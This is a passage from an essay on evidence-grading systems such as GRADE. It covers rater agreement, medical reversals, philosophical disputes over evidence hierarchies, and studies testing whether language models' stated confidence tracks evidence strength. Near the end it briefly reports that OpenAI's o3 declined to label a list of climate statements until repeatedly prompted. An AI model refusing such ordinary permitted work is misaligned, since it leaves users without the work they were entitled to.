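In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), pairs of professional reviewers independently graded 160 summaries of evidence using a slightly adapted version of GRADE. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.56 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.68), where 1 would mean identical grades. Agreement was no higher even though the reviewers had done a practice exercise and both members of each pair saw the same summary, so they did not have to agree on which studies to include.

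Teams writing a single review often report better agreement. They usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* gives a kappa of 0.85. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer graded evidence alongside three colleagues, with kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00. People on the same team can agree on rules in advance, so high agreement within a team doesn't show that another team would assign the same levels.

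Different teams use different rules. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe three reviews that required one, two and three flawed items respectively to class a study as having a high risk of bias. Some teams depart from GRADE altogether. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients* sets the level by counting how many of the five domains are satisfactory, with five for high, four for moderate, and so on. This method ignores the starting level and treats a fatal flaw the same as a modest one.

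*Utilization of palliative care services and associated factors among cancer patients* applies Core GRADE to the share of Ethiopian cancer patients who use palliative care, although Core GRADE is meant for comparing treatments. The review lists serious problems with bias, inconsistency and imprecision, but still rates the evidence low. Observational evidence about treatments would start at low, and any one of these problems would reduce it to very low. A program that collected published GRADE levels would treat the review's rating as if it meant the same thing as a rating of evidence about treatments.

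### Whether the levels predict stable results

Consistent labels could still be poor guides to the truth. Researchers seldom know a treatment's true effect, so Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans tested whether an estimate stayed stable as new trials came in. They started with 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reports. Each body of evidence had a high rating and included more than eight randomized trials. For each one, they pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or six, and summarized the evidence as it would have looked at that point. Thirteen reviewers graded the resulting 160 summaries without knowing the final result. An early estimate counted as stable if its statistical significance did not change and its size stayed similar to the final estimate, under three definitions of "similar".

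They compared the results with what people think the levels mean. *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods* (Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier survey of 244 producers and users of systematic reviews, who gave the minimum chance that an estimate at each level would not change substantially. Their average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low, with very low fixed in advance at 0%.

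Moderate-level estimates were stable about as often as expected. Only 71% to 76% of high-level estimates were stable, depending on the definition of stability. At the very low level, where people expected at most 33% to be stable, 54% were stable even under the strictest definition. The C index, which measures discrimination in the same way as AUROC, was between 0.56 and 0.58. Given one estimate that stayed stable and one that changed, using the levels to pick the stable one would work only slightly better than chance.

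These results are discouraging, but the design probably makes GRADE look somewhat worse than it is. Only 17 summaries received a high level, so the gap between 76% and 86% is fewer than two summaries. All the evidence came from topics that eventually produced many trials and a high rating, which excludes claims like the one about Brazil nuts, where hardly anyone followed up a single small study. The final estimates also included the early trials, which helped weak early results look stable. A sample with more badly designed studies might have contained more differences in quality for the levels to distinguish.

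A later study, *Empirical evaluation of fundamental principles of evidence-based medicine*, compared about 200 Cochrane reviews with their updates and found that low certainty ratings changed more often than high ones, as they should. But the estimated effects shifted by a similar amount on average whether certainty had gone up or down. This gives some support for reading a low rating as a sign that the assessment may change, but much less for reading it as a sign that the effect is exaggerated.

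### Medical reversals

Some widely accepted claims turn out to be wrong. In a 2019 paper in *eLife*, Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 randomized trials from three leading medical journals and found 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that proved no better in a trial than an earlier or simpler standard of care. The reversals came from about 13% of the trials, but that isn't the share of medical practices that don't work, because researchers tend to test practices they doubt and leading journals tend to publish surprising results.

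A well-known reversal shows how GRADE can help raters spot results that may not hold up. In 2001, a trial of 263 patients with severe sepsis found that an intensive early treatment protocol cut deaths in hospital from 46.5% to 30.5%, a relative reduction of about 34%. Many hospitals adopted the protocol. Under Core GRADE, raters should be suspicious of relative reductions above 40%, and possibly of those above 30%, and should compare the number of patients with the number a trial would need to detect a more modest effect. Detecting a 25% relative reduction would have taken about 550 patients. The trial had fewer than half as many, so a rater who used the 30% cut-off would have rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate at best. Three later trials with about 4,200 patients found no reduction in deaths.

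The catalogue is useful for testing models because it contains claims that many textbooks once stated confidently. It does not give each practice's GRADE level before its reversal, so it can't be used to calculate how often high-certainty claims fail. The grades in Tayebi Arasteh's corpus can't replace the missing levels because they are generous. A GRADE rater would probably have rated many of the same practices lower, even before the trials that overturned them.

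### Using the levels as labels

GRADE levels seem good enough to teach a model the broad difference between strong and weak evidence, but too noisy to support fine distinctions. If trained reviewers often disagree about whether evidence is low or moderate, a model should not lose much credit for confusing the two. Confusing very low with high is far more serious. Developers can have two people grade each claim independently and keep both grades, so that they can compare how much the model disagrees with each person to how much the two people disagree with each other.

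Regrading all the evidence under one set of rules, as *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* did, also helps because the original reviews might have varied in strictness. Each label needs the exact claim, including any threshold, since the pneumonia evidence could correctly be rated either high or moderate depending on the threshold. The label also needs the date of the evidence, or a model could be marked wrong when its answer reflects a trial that the raters had not seen.

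The levels are also very unevenly distributed. *Efficacy and Evidence Certainty of High‐Frequency rTMS for Cognitive Impairment*, a review of magnetic brain stimulation, gives levels for 54 outcomes. Only one is high and 22 are very low. A model that always answered "very low" would be right on 41% of them, so plain accuracy is a poor measure unless the developer balances the test set.

The survey figures are a poor basis for converting a level into a probability that a claim is true, though such a conversion would let researchers score a model's stated confidence in the usual way. The figures show what people expect, and in the one direct test the highest and lowest levels did not behave as expected. They also refer to whether an estimate will change rather than whether a claim is true. In the pneumonia example, the claim rated moderate had a 95% probability when only sampling error was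 taken into account, far above the 61% minimum from the survey.

A developer could instead measure how often claims at each level hold up in later large trials, and use those rates for similar claims. This would be a real improvement, but it would give only an average for each level. When certainty is very low, the studies add little to what we already knew, so the probability that a claim is true depends mostly on background knowledge. For example, suppose one tiny trial finds that a new statin lowers LDL cholesterol, and another finds that a magnetic bracelet does. A rater could reasonably give both claims the same level, but the statin claim is probably true, because other statins lower LDL, and the bracelet claim is probably false.

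## Choosing a grading rule when experts dispute the hierarchy of evidence

GRADE's different starting levels for randomized trials and observational studies come from an older idea, the hierarchy of evidence, which ranks types of study by how much their results should be trusted. Philosophers, statisticians and doctors have argued about such rankings for decades. A developer who trains a model on graded claims takes a side in that argument, even if they don't realize it.

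### How the hierarchies arose

In *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972), the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane argued that health services should rely on randomized trials. A Canadian task force on health check-ups published the first modern hierarchy of evidence in 1979. It ranked randomized trials first, observational studies second, and expert opinion and clinical experience third. The evidence-based medicine movement adopted similar rankings in the 1990s, often placing systematic reviews of trials above single trials. In *The Pyramid Schema*, Blunt (2026) counted 195 versions of the hierarchy.

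Many people know the hierarchy as a pyramid. Blunt traces the first pyramid to the winter of 1996–97, when Martin Mellish drew it in Microsoft Paint in about 20 minutes for an online course for medical students. Mellish told Blunt that the course was never meant to offer a theoretically defensible framework. Textbooks and websites have since reproduced the design widely, often without a source, so a language model's training data probably contains the ranking far more often than any argument for it.

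There is a good argument for ranking randomized trials above observational studies, though. Without random assignment, other differences between treated and untreated people (confounders) can affect the results. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) gives the example of hormone therapy after the menopause. A 1987 study compared 2,656 women who took estrogen with 3,437 who did not, and found fewer deaths among the users. Other studies had similar results, and doctors prescribed hormones widely. Then, in 2002, a large randomized trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women taking hormones. In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which suggests that the two groups differed in ways unrelated to the treatment. Systematic reviews rank higher still because they collect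 all the trials, so a reader is less likely to be misled by one chance result.

### What randomization guarantees

The philosopher John Worrall (2002) pointed out in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* that randomization does not make the two groups in a trial alike in every respect, although some textbooks claim it does. A coin can easily put more of the frail patients in one group. He added that there are indefinitely many possible confounders, so even if each is unlikely to be badly unbalanced, the probability that at least one is unbalanced may be high.

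Worrall is right about that, but it matters less than it seems to, because a trial's result depends on the combined effect of all the other causes, and the groups don't have to match on each one. Suppose untreated patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points. That spread already includes the effects of all the causes, whether there are ten or ten thousand. With 100 patients assigned at random to each group, the difference these causes create between the group averages has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4 points, and will be under about 2.8 points in 95% of randomizations. With 1,000 patients per group, the limit is about 0.9 points. The trial's confidence interval already allows for this difference. *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, by the statistician Stephen Senn (2012), defends trials against Worrall's objection, and *Does randomization assert the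 balance across trial arms?* (Maziarz, 2025) argues that the objection conflicts with statistical theory.

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make a more modest criticism that holds up. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, they explain that randomization makes an estimate right on average over hypothetical repetitions of the trial, but doesn't limit the error in the one trial researchers actually ran. Significance tests can also mislead when the treatment affects a few people far more than the rest.

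Worrall fully accepts one argument for randomizing. If doctors choose who gets a new treatment, they may steer frail patients away from it, which makes it look better than it is. Random assignment prevents this, although he thinks any other method that kept doctors' preferences out would work as well. He also cites the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who remarked that such selection can easily create a twofold difference in outcomes but cannot plausibly create a tenfold one. Most useful new treatments have modest effects that selection could mimic, which is a strong practical reason to want randomized trials.

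Worrall's main example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. More than 80% of babies with one such condition had died under the usual care. Doctors in Michigan who used ECMO reported that fewer than 20% died. Worrall thinks this was already solid evidence, and that the later trials may have caused unnecessary deaths. In the first trial, all 11 babies given ECMO survived and the one baby given the usual care died. In the second, all nine given ECMO survived and four of the ten given the usual care died.

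The second trial also shows a problem with the earlier comparison with past patients. The researchers had planned to stop at the fourth death in either group. If only 20% of babies still survived with the usual care, the chance of six or more survivors before the fourth death would have been about 0.3%. Care had probably improved, or the babies were less ill, so the earlier comparison exaggerated the benefit. A larger British trial in 1996, which included babies with other lung problems, recorded 30 deaths among 93 babies assigned to ECMO and 54 among 92 assigned to the usual care. Worrall was right that ECMO saved lives, but the trials gave a better idea of how many. A well-calibrated assistant in 1984 could have been confident that ECMO helped, and much less confident that it cut deaths from 80% to 20%.

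Worrall also disputes the claim that observational studies routinely exaggerate benefits. Comparisons from the 1970s and 1980s had found that they did, but two reviews published in 2000 found that well-designed observational studies and trials gave similar results on average. This is a fair reason not to dismiss observational studies. But a rater cannot tell from average agreement which observational result to trust, and the studies of hormone therapy also looked sound. Starting observational studies at a lower level is reasonable if the rater can then raise their rating.

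### Applying a result to other people

Even a perfect trial measures a treatment's effect only on the people in it. Deaton and Cartwright point out that a treatment usually needs other conditions, which they call support factors, to work. Suppose a school meal raises test scores by 10 points for hungry children and does nothing for others. In a trial where 60% of the children are hungry, the average effect is 6 points. In a district where 10% are hungry, it is 1 point.

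Real programmes vary just as much. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how far school attendance rises when governments pay poor families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. The estimates ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four were positive. Cartwright (2012) discusses a nutrition project in Bangladesh modelled on one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where malnutrition had fallen significantly. Both combined feeding, health care and teaching mothers about food, but the Bangladesh project had little effect on malnutrition. One likely reason is that husbands there often did the shopping and mothers-in-law often controlled the food, so teaching mothers changed less.

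GRADE allows for this problem by letting raters lower the level for indirectness. This works if the rater knows which differences between the two groups of people matter, but the trial often cannot reveal them. The problem is also much smaller for some treatments than for others. *When Does What Works Work*, by Kenny, Ritchie and Robinson, notes that a vaccine that works in one place will often work elsewhere, while results that depend on institutions or culture carry over less well. A label therefore needs to name the population, and a model should learn that "worked in Tamil Nadu" and "works" are different claims.

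### Whether to rank study types at all

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, wants to abandon the rankings altogether. He argues that a hierarchy ranks ideal types of study, while doctors have to use real studies, some of which are very poor. His example is RECORD, a randomized trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The drug's manufacturer began the trial after smaller ones suggested that the drug caused heart disease. RECORD counted hospital admissions and deaths from any cardiovascular cause, including many that the drug could not have caused, which made any harm harder to see. The participants were also unusually healthy. Their heart attack rate was about 40% of the rate among similar people outside the trial.

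Stegenga adds that no single ranking suits every question. Researchers design most trials to detect benefits, and doctors discover most serious harms from reports and observational data after a drug is on sale. A hierarchy that puts trials first for both benefits and harms will make drugs look safer than they are.

These are strong objections to the strictest hierarchies, such as the one behind a 2005 textbook that advised doctors to stop reading any study that wasn't randomized. They are weaker against GRADE, which lets raters mark down a trial like RECORD and mark up good observational studies. Howick also defends a flexible version, in which all evidence of sufficient quality counts together. Stegenga replies that anyone who makes these concessions has given up the hierarchy, and that Howick does not explain how to weigh the different kinds of evidence. The first point is mostly about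 terminology. The second is fair and also applies to GRADE.

Stegenga thinks checklists with many weighted items are better, though he admits they have problems too. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999), Jüni and colleagues applied 25 such scales to 17 trials of a blood thinner. Whether the trials rated as better showed a benefit depended on the scale. Somebody has to choose the weights, even though a numerical score looks more precise than four levels, and a model trained on the scores would learn those choices too.

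### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), Williamson stresses that researchers need to show only that a mechanism exists, not its details. He counts a claim as established when we can be confident both that it is true and that further evidence will not overturn it, a condition close to Keynes's idea of evidential weight.

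Howick objects that doctors often use treatments without knowing their mechanisms. They used aspirin for pain for about a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not fully understand general anaesthesia. He also warns that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors badly, as with the heart rhythm drugs that increased deaths. Williamson answers that good trials can show that a mechanism exists by ruling out the other explanations for a correlation. Howick finds this circular. The reply saves the thesis but makes it less useful for grading, because a claim supported only by excellent trials now passes.

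The thesis is more useful when trials are missing or suggest an absurd conclusion. In 2002, the International Agency for Research on Cancer found only limited human evidence that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. The agency later judged the link established, mainly because laboratory work had shown how the acid causes cancer. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but the agency did not extend that finding to people because the effect depends on a protein that only male rats have. A ranking that puts all laboratory work at the bottom cannot explain either decision.

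Both sides use a tongue-in-cheek trial by Leonard Leibovici (2001) as their example of an absurd result. In 2000, he randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one of them. That group had shorter hospital stays and shorter fevers, all of which had ended years before the prayer. Williamson says we should reject the result because no mechanism could produce it. Howick thinks the trial's flaws are enough to reject it, since it found no clear difference in deaths, it may have tested many outcomes, and the differences it did find were tiny.

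A probability calculation gives the same answer. The result for hospital stays had a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 100 trials. By a standard bound, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a real effect by at most about eight, so odds of one in a million would rise to at most about eight in a million. Williamson objects that the starting odds are subjective. They are, but hardly any reasonable choice would change the conclusion here.

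### What the parachute papers show

In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a spoof systematic review in the *BMJ*. They looked for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the strictest supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer for such a trial. Similarly, *Philosophical essentials in evidence-based medicine* (Howick, 2008) lists rabies vaccines and tracheotomies among well-supported medical treatments that no randomized trial has tested.

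Robert Yeh and colleagues ran the trial in 2018. Of the 92 people they approached, 23 agreed to jump from a parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or had a major injury.

Critics of hierarchies can fairly claim that we can be almost certain something works without a trial when its effect is huge and we understand why it happens, as with parachutes, and that a randomized trial can give a useless answer if it enrols the wrong people. Defenders can reply that GRADE already raises the rating of evidence for very large effects and lowers it for indirectness, and that few treatments are like parachutes. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes et al., 2018) identified 35 practices that medical papers had compared to parachutes. Researchers had planned or run randomized trials of 22 of them, and only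 six of those showed a clear benefit. A model that learned to use the parachute argument for every untested treatment would often be wrong.

### Smoking and lung cancer

The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is about as secure as any in medicine, even though no trial has randomly assigned people to thirty years of smoking. In a 1956 report on British doctors, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found 0.07 lung cancer deaths a year per 1,000 non-smokers and 1.66 per 1,000 among the heaviest smokers, with lighter smokers in between. That 24-fold difference is well beyond what Doll and Peto thought selection could produce.

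R. A. Fisher, the statistician who pioneered randomized experiments, was not convinced. He suggested that some genes might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered this kind of objection in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of cancer by *k*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and *p*₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is

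(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀).

This ratio stays below *p*₁/*p*₀ however large *k* is. To explain a ninefold difference, the factor would have to be more than nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. For a 24-fold difference, fewer than about 4% of non-smokers could have it, even if every heavy smoker did, and nobody has found such a factor.

Russo and Williamson say that doctors did not fully accept the link between smoking and lung cancer until they knew the mechanism. Howick replies that governments could have saved many lives by acting sooner. Researchers had produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar by 1953, but it was not until 1996 that researchers showed that a chemical in smoke damages a particular gene at the same places where it is mutated in lung tumours. Waiting for that much detail would have been a serious mistake, and Williamson's current version of the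 thesis does not require it.

### Subjects without trials

Most claims about history can't be graded with a ranking of study designs. Herodotus wrote that more than five million people marched into Greece with the Persian king Xerxes in 480 BC, but most modern historians think the number was no more than a few hundred thousand. To judge such a claim, they ask how the writer could have known, what he had to gain, whether an army that size could have found enough water, and whether an independent account exists.

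In mathematics, a proof settles a question, but even a very large number of examples may not. The logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below *x*, gives slightly too high a count for every *x* that anyone has checked directly. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low a count for infinitely many *x*. A model should therefore distinguish "proved" from "true in every case checked".

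Evidence about current events can change within hours, and every report of an earthquake's death toll may rely on one official. A useful label would record who counted the deaths, when they counted them, whether anyone else had confirmed the figure, and when the label expires.

Worrall's principle is that evidence supports a claim well when it rules out the plausible alternative explanations, such as that a historical writer exaggerated or that news outlets all copied one mistake. This fits all of these subjects better than any list of study types. However, it provides no method for sorting evidence into levels, and two graders may disagree about which alternatives are plausible.

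### Three grading rules

A developer could apply one hierarchy to every field, write a separate rule for each field, or collect labels from graders who follow different rules, without resolving their disagreements. The table shows what each option would teach a model about smoking if one grader in ten never rated evidence above "low" without a trial.

| Grading rule | Label for "Smoking causes lung cancer" | What the model would learn to say |
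|---|---|---|
| One strict hierarchy | Low | "Smoking may cause lung cancer, but the evidence is weak." |
| A rule for each field, with GRADE for health | High, after two steps up for the large effect | "Smoking causes lung cancer." |
| All graders' labels | Nine high, one low | "Smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence is observational, and a few experts would grade it lower for that reason." |

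A strict hierarchy is simple, and graders who use it will usually give the same label. But it underrates the evidence that smoking is harmful, and it would put nearly all historical evidence in the lowest level. Separate rules for each field avoid these problems, but they take more work and leave some awkward borderline cases. For example, both historians and epidemiologists study how many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic, so either field's rules could apply.

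Keeping every label preserves useful information, but developers have to use the labels carefully. Averaging a "high" and a "low" gives "moderate", which neither grader believes. Reporting every dissent can also create false balance. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look uncertain, and a model that reported every dissent would have helped them. The strict grader in the table may not doubt that smoking causes cancer, because her label follows from her rule about trials. Developers should therefore ask graders for their reasons and, separately, whether they believe the claim.

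Using a separate rule for each field seems best, keeping each grader's label and reasons wherever graders disagree. The model should mention a disagreement only when it could affect what the user believes or does. If asked about smoking, it should just say that smoking causes lung cancer. If asked about ECMO in 1985, it should have said that the machine very probably saved lives, that doctors disagreed about whether comparisons with past patients were good enough, and that the size of the benefit was still uncertain.

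## Testing whether a model's stated confidence follows the evidence

Researchers can use a set of graded claims to test whether a model's stated confidence follows the grades. The usual calibration tests cannot show this because they need claims labeled true or false, and weakly supported claims rarely have such labels. In Tayebi Arasteh's corpus of clinical claims, 9,995 of the 10,002 claims graded "low" have no "true" or "false" label. The usual tests would have to leave out nearly all of these claims, which are the ones an assistant is most likely to overstate.

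Even with a complete answer key, a model can do well on a calibration test without following the evidence. Claims that appear often in training text are usually true, and models usually get them right. A model that based its confidence only on how often a claim was repeated would therefore look fairly well calibrated on a quiz about capital cities, but it would be badly overconfident about a popular health claim with little evidence behind it.

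### Designing a better test

A better test needs claims whose evidence has a known grade. It also has to separate that grade from whether the claim is true and how often it is repeated, both of which usually accompany good evidence.

The grades can come from systematic reviews. Researchers should rewrite every claim in the same unhedged form, such as "Drug A reduces outcome B in patients with C". Otherwise the wording can reveal the grade, since a sentence containing "may" probably comes from a review that found weak evidence.

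A claim's truth is harder to separate from its evidence grade. Researchers could use claims that reviewers graded before the model's training data ended and that a large trial settled afterwards, so that the model could have read the early evidence but not the outcome. If half the claims at each grade turned out to be true, a model that was merely good at guessing outcomes would not appear to follow the grades. Reversing some of the claims would not work, because strong evidence that statins lower LDL cholesterol is also strong evidence against the claim that they raise it.

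This set would be unsuitable for measuring ordinary calibration, because a model that follows the evidence would state high confidence in the high-grade claims, and half of those would be false. It would also go out of date, since the next model's training data would probably include the later trials.

To measure how often a name or claim is repeated in a model's training text, researchers need that text, which most companies keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI has published it for its OLMo 2 models. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched that text for the exact names of people, places and concepts, and compared common names with names that appeared only once. Counting claims is harder because people word them in many ways. A search for "vinegar" near "weight loss" would also find articles that debunk the claim that vinegar helps people lose weight. Researchers would have to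 read a sample of the matches, or have a program sort them, to estimate how many assert the claim.

### Four claims and a regression

The table is an illustration. The claims are real, but the frequencies and the model's stated confidence are invented.

| | Strongly supported | Weakly supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Often repeated** (100,000 passages) | "Statins lower LDL cholesterol": 93% | "Apple cider vinegar helps people lose weight": 78% |
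| **Seldom repeated** (100 passages) | "Ramosetron reduces vomiting after general anaesthesia": 75% | "One serving of Brazil nuts lowers LDL cholesterol for a month": 60% |

Few people outside hospitals have heard of the anti-nausea drug ramosetron, but a 2020 Cochrane review rated the evidence for this claim as high certainty. The evidence on vinegar and weight comes from a few small trials, yet the imaginary model is more confident about vinegar.

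A regression separates the effects of evidence and repetition. If the grade runs from 0 for very low to 3 for high, and the weakly supported claims have a grade of 0, these four values fit the equation

stated confidence = 48 + 5 × grade + 6 × log₁₀(frequency).

For ramosetron this gives 48 + 15 + 12 = 75. Each additional grade of evidence adds 5 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in repetition adds 6. A model that followed only the evidence would have a frequency coefficient close to zero and a larger grade coefficient.

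A test that doesn't account for how often claims are repeated can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose another model ignores evidence and states 78% confidence for every claim that is often repeated and 60% for every other claim. In a typical sample, perhaps 80% of the strongly supported claims and 20% of the weakly supported ones are often repeated. The model's average confidence would be 74.4% for strong claims and 63.6% for weak ones. A researcher who compared only those averages would wrongly conclude that the model followed the evidence.

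A line can fit four claims exactly without proving anything, so a real test needs several hundred. With 100 claims in each cell and a within-cell standard deviation of 15 points in confidence, the 95% margin of error for the difference in confidence between claims with strong and weak evidence would be about 3 points. The researchers should add a variable to the equation for whether each claim is true, and ask each question in several ways. They should also ask separately how likely the claim is to be true and how strong the evidence is.

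The frequency coefficient would not measure error alone, because claims within one GRADE level still differ in how much evidence they have, and people may repeat the better supported ones more often. A regression also cannot show that repetition caused the confidence. Showing that would take an experiment that changed the training text.

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have measured evidence grade, truth and frequency together, though several have measured some of them. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces the confidence that OLMo models state back to their training data. Ye and colleagues compared exposure with correctness but did not grade the evidence. The largest model they tested was right about 84% of the time when it judged its own answers to questions based on academic text it had trained on, but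 only about 55% of the time for questions about news from after its training. But the model had answered 83% of the academic questions correctly, so it would have scored nearly as well on those by calling every answer right.

The nearest precedent in medicine is *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025). The researchers turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions, and eight models answered "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" from memory. The third label is a rough grade of the evidence, but the researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence.

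Vladika and colleagues also counted how often the title of each review appeared in the training text of OLMo 2, and found that older reviews appeared more often. The regression should therefore include the age of the claim. Otherwise, familiarity with old research may look like an effect of repetition. Later reviews had changed the verdict on 512 questions, and the models gave the outdated answer to these between 32% and 41% of the time. Choosing at random among three labels would produce the outdated answer 33% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models preferred outdated conclusions. These 512 questions would still be a good place to look for claims whose grades changed.

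### A test of 22 models on clinical claims

Tayebi Arasteh's June 2026 study is the most direct test of whether models can state the strength of evidence. Its corpus has 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of them have one of four grades. The study tested 22 openly available models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four were reasoning models.

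Tayebi Arasteh compared asking each model for a grade with training a probe to predict it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on 14,425 graded claims, then used both methods to grade another 3,093.

| Method | Share of grades correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% |
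| Probe (median model) | 47.0% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| Asking the model, with eight examples (median) | 21.8% |
| Asking the model, without examples (median) | 22.2% |

The probes had a median AUROC of 71.8, where 50 is chance. The models' stated grades had almost no correlation with the true grades (−0.03 without examples, compared with 0.34 for the probes). Six models could not give usable grades without examples because they nearly always chose the same grade or did not follow the required format. The study concludes that the models carry information about evidence strength that they do not express.

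The gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Nearly half the test claims were graded "low", and the probe could learn this proportion from its training data, while the models had no access to it. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and they still clearly favour the probe.

The study's controls suggest that the probes mostly picked up the wording of the claims. A classifier using only counts of words and short letter sequences had an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any of the probes, and adding the activations did not improve it for any model. Probes trained on claims from two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52.0, barely above chance. The best probe result, 75.7, came from the smallest model, which would be odd if the probes were detecting an understanding of evidence. Within a single source, where the writing style is similar, the median fell to 59.9.

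Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth. In a set of claims where the two were unrelated, the direction in the activations that predicted the evidence grade did not predict truth. But the high-grade claims in that set came mainly from one group of sources and the low-grade claims from another. The probe separated the two grades almost perfectly, but it could have relied on differences in style between the sources.

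### What the labels measure

The labels are a more serious problem. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) come from Trialstreamer, a database of findings extracted automatically from reports of randomized trials. Its software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that estimate and labelled the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low".

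Each of these labels rates a single trial, unlike a GRADE level. If a badly run trial found that statins lower LDL cholesterol, its finding would be labelled "very low", and a model that answered "high" because it knew about the other trials would be marked wrong. Risk of bias is also only one of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down, and the labels' cut-offs depend on the other trials in the database.

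A model shown only the claim may be unable to work out the label. For example, the claim "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces" (lightly edited here) is labelled "very low", but it does not identify the trial or describe how the researchers ran it. Even an expert in dental materials could do little more than guess, and the study has no human comparison to show how well experts do. The poor results for stated grades may therefore be due more to the task than to the models.

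The smaller sources have other problems. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives medical services letter grades that combine certainty with the size of the benefit. A D means moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. The corpus converts every D to "very low", yet it converts a sister panel's finding of strong evidence against a community health programme to "high". It labels the use of statins to prevent heart disease in some adults with risk factors "low", although the Task Force's C grade means at least moderate certainty of a small benefit.

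The medical reversals were meant to supply well-supported claims that are false, and they make up 395 of the 513 claims labelled "high". The one example printed in full describes a trial in Sri Lanka in which lockable pesticide containers failed to reduce self-poisoning, gives the numbers, and calls this a reversal. It is labelled "high" and "false", but it correctly reports that the containers did not work, so a model that judged it true would be right. These texts are also easy to recognize because their median length is 130 words, compared with 9 for the Task Force's claims.

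The study gives good reason to distrust probes that researchers have not checked against simple word counts, but much weaker evidence that models cannot grade a body of research. It also leaves out the leading commercial models, which are much more capable than any of the 22 it includes. A better set of labels would use GRADE levels from published reviews, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) did for agents that search the literature. Those agents' most frequent failure was wording that did not fit the GRADE level, usually because it was too strong.

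Recalling evidence is also a different task from responding to it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that when researchers put the evidence in the prompt, stronger evidence significantly raised the model's stated confidence.

### Comparing models with climate scientists

An earlier test avoided some of these problems by using confidence labels that experts had assigned to whole bodies of evidence. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often end a sentence with such a label. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 of these sentences, removed the labels, and asked models to label a test set of 300 as low, medium, high or very high confidence.

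After seeing four examples, GPT-4 chose the right confidence level for 47.0% of the statements. Three volunteers who were not climate experts scored 36.2%, and answering "medium" every time would have scored 33%. GPT-4 was too confident about the low-confidence statements. It labeled only 5 of the 50 correctly, and its average answer for them was about "medium".

Some of this success probably came from recall. GPT-4 distinguished the levels better in the report published before the training cutoff of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, than in the two published later. When the experts' confidence rose by one level, GPT-4's rose by an average of 0.45 levels for the earlier report and 0.30 for the later ones. The reports cover different subjects, so the later statements may also have been harder.

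Newer models did little better in 2025. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right. A small text classifier trained on the other ClimateX statements got 53.7%, despite having far less general knowledge. OpenAI's o3 declined to label the whole list and, after repeated prompting, wrote a short program that searched for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program got 40.7%, more than the volunteers. As with the clinical claims, a good part of the answer could be guessed from the wording.

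With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the reports are online with the labels still in place, so the model could have found the original sentence.

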